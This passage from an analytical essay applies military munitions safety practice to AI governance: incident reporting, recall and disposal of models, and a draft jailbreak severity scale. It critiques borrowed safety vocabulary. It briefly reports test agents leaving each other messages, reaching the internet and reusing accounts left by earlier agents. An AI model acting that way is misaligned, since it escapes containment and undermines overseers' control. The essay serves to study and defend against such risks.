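This rule carries over better than the matrix because it doesn't need a probability or a fixed purpose, only a list of required tests drawn up in advance. Developers already do something similar when they are unsure. As O'Brien and colleagues note, Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent. The munitions rule would make this precaution routine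 and extend it to cases where a developer skipped tests because it was in a hurry.

A developer releasing open weights has to do all this before publication, because afterwards it can record new evidence but can no longer decide against taking the risk.

### Learning from accidents

Accident reports are useful only if they lead to changes. Under MIL-STD-882E, the office responsible for a system must help investigate its most serious mishaps, analyse the hazards that contributed to them and recommend changes to the equipment, especially ones that make human error less likely. If an accident shows that a risk is higher than people thought, somebody has to accept that risk again.

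If OpenAI had followed this rule, it would have reopened the risk assessment for its agent tests after the security alert of 27 June 2026. The tests could have continued only after an official accepted the new risk that agents could leave each other messages and reach the internet. The staff might still have accepted that risk, but they would have had to write down why.

California and New York now require large developers to report some incidents to the state within days. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share the safeguards it builds in response. Such reporting suits hosted models because the developer has records to search. The developer may still learn of an accident late, as when Anthropic found its January break-in months afterwards.

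Munitions reporting covers unintended harm. AI developers also need reports of deliberate misuse, which are harder to get because the person responsible has good reason to hide it. With an open-weight model, the developer may never hear about unintended harm or misuse. A hospital attacked by an AI agent can report the attack, but may not know which model the agent was running.

Some causes of accidents are so odd that other engineers would be unlikely to discover them without a report. Redington mentions certified components that failed because somebody had marked them "pass". AISI's report of agents reusing accounts left by earlier agents is a similarly useful warning to anyone running repeated tests.

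### Recall and disposal

An army that finds a fault in a batch of shells has to locate the shells, stop units from using them and bring them back. A developer can stop people using a hosted model much faster, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. That shutdown is the closest thing so far to a recall of a leading model, and the corrected version returned within three weeks.

This recall was easier than some future ones might be. Anthropic could stop the service at its source, but when the model came back, the company restored its own products first and had to re-enable access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A copy on a customer's own system is harder to recall. Anthropic could not shut down Claude Gov on the Pentagon's computers, so it would have needed the Pentagon's help to recall a faulty version.

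Munitions designers plan for weapons they won't get back. An older version of the US fuze standard, *MIL-STD-1316E*, requires features that help disposal teams make a fuze safe. It also requires electrically fired fuzes to lose their firing energy within 30 minutes of failing or reaching the end of their armed life. In Janow's slides, the limit is as short a period as practical instead of 30 minutes.

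A developer can do something similar for a hosted model by issuing access keys that expire, so that a forgotten account stops working. Nobody has an equivalent for published weights. A developer could add an expiry date to the software that runs them, but a user could delete it. The International AI Safety Report, which O'Brien and colleagues quote, says there is no way to roll back all existing copies of a published model.

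Copying also limits disposal. Destroying a shell ends the danger from it, but a developer that deletes a hosted model must also find the backups and saved training copies, and deleting all of these doesn't remove a stolen copy. The developer may also want to keep one secure copy to investigate past accidents.

The best substitute safety measure for open-weight models is to help the people who may have to deal with them. MIL-STD-882E includes a separate task for providing data to bomb-disposal teams. The publisher of a model could similarly tell defenders, such as water companies, what attacks the model can carry out and how to recognise them, ideally before release. That wouldn't make the model safe, but it might give defenders some time to prepare.

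### Rating a jailbreak

After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It complained that developers had no agreed way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none to decide when to act. The June 2026 draft has four criteria:

1. **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models.
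2. **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack the same technique makes possible.
3. **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
4. **Discoverability:** how easily somebody could obtain the technique.

The first two criteria measure what an attacker gains, and the others measure how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that somebody is already using to devastate a power grid, Anthropic says it would start adding preliminary protections as soon as it confirmed the severity. It also planned to have a team watch for reports around the clock.

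The scale looks a little like the military matrix, with two criteria for severity and two for likelihood, but people would use them to rate different things:

| | MIL-STD-882E matrix | Anthropic's draft scale |
|---|---|---|
| What people rate | A hazard in a particular system | A way past a model's safeguards |
| Severity | Deaths, injuries, environmental damage and money lost | Advantage over existing tools, and range of attacks |
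| Likelihood | Chance of a mishap over the life of an item or stock | Effort needed, and ease of finding the technique |
| Deliberate misuse | Not a mishap | The main concern |
| Accident with no jailbreak | Can be rated | Can't be rated |
| What the rating decides | Who must accept the risk | How urgently the developer responds |

A developer needs some way to rate both the attack on Hugging Face and a criminal's use of Fable 5. Anthropic's scale would not cover the attack, because nobody had jailbroken the agents, and the matrix would not cover the criminal's use, because the criminal meant to do harm.

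Amazon's jailbreak shows how the scale could help. By Anthropic's account, it would score low on capability gain, because weaker models could do the same things, and low on breadth, because it unlocked only one borderline kind of behaviour. Officials said it unlocked the full abilities of the more dangerous version, so by their account it would score high on both. A shared scale would have made clear what the two sides needed to test, though not who was right. The first criterion, capability gain, closely matches Anthropic's own defence in the dispute.

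A less obvious problem with that criterion is that its baseline changes over time. If an open-weight model matches GPT-6 Astra in 2027, a jailbreak that unlocks Astra's hacking abilities will offer little beyond existing tools, and the jailbreak's score will fall. The lower score is reasonable for deciding how urgently to fix the jailbreak, because an attacker could download the other model instead. But the score would fall even though hospitals were in more danger than before. A munitions officer wouldn't lower the severity rating of an explosion because other people nearby had also acquired explosives.

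Khlaaf had already criticised two scoring schemes from computer security, CVSS and DREAD. She cites research that finds such scores subjective, and argues that they rate individual weaknesses without examining how the whole system could cause harm. Her criticism also applies to the jailbreak scale. DREAD (damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability) does at least score how much damage an attack would do and how many people it would affect. Anthropic's draft has no separate criterion for either, although its power-grid example suggests that both would count in the worst cases. The draft also doesn't explain how to combine four scores into one.

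The scale can still help a security team decide which of 50 reports to handle first, since four rough scores are probably better than order of arrival. But the scores are a poor basis for deciding whether to release the model.

### Borrowed words

The most general objection to selective transfer is that people may adopt the terms without the work behind them. Khlaaf warned in 2023 that AI developers were using established safety and security terms without the rigour those terms imply, which could give people "a false sense of assurance and safety". One of her examples is red teaming. In computer security, it means a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to intruders. In AI, it has come to mean trying to get harmful outputs from a model, which she thinks is closer to stress testing. A customer who hears that a model has passed red teaming may think the company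 has shown that it can detect an intruder.

Numbers can mislead in the same way. Engineers can measure how often a metal part breaks at random, but software fails systematically because of its design. Khlaaf adds that a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns, not what it learns, and that methods for checking ordinary software don't transfer well to such models. If a developer used the military matrix to rate harm from a model "Improbable", readers might assume the rating rests on test evidence that doesn't exist.

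She is right about the danger, and munitions terms may be especially prone to it because they sound exact. But she still wants AI developers to adopt the method along with the vocabulary, rather than invent everything themselves, and to state what a system is for before they rate its risks.

The munitions rules also provide some protection against unsupported claims. An analyst can't cite user training as grounds for calling a hazard eliminated, and a programme that skips the required software analysis has to record a higher risk. AI developers who adopted these rules would often have to make more modest claims about their models, for example that filtering had reduced a hazard but not removed it, or that two safeguards reading the same text weren't independent.

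A developer can also adopt a practice without using its name. If "recall" makes people think that published weights can be retrieved, the developer should say that it has released a corrected version and that the old one is still in circulation.
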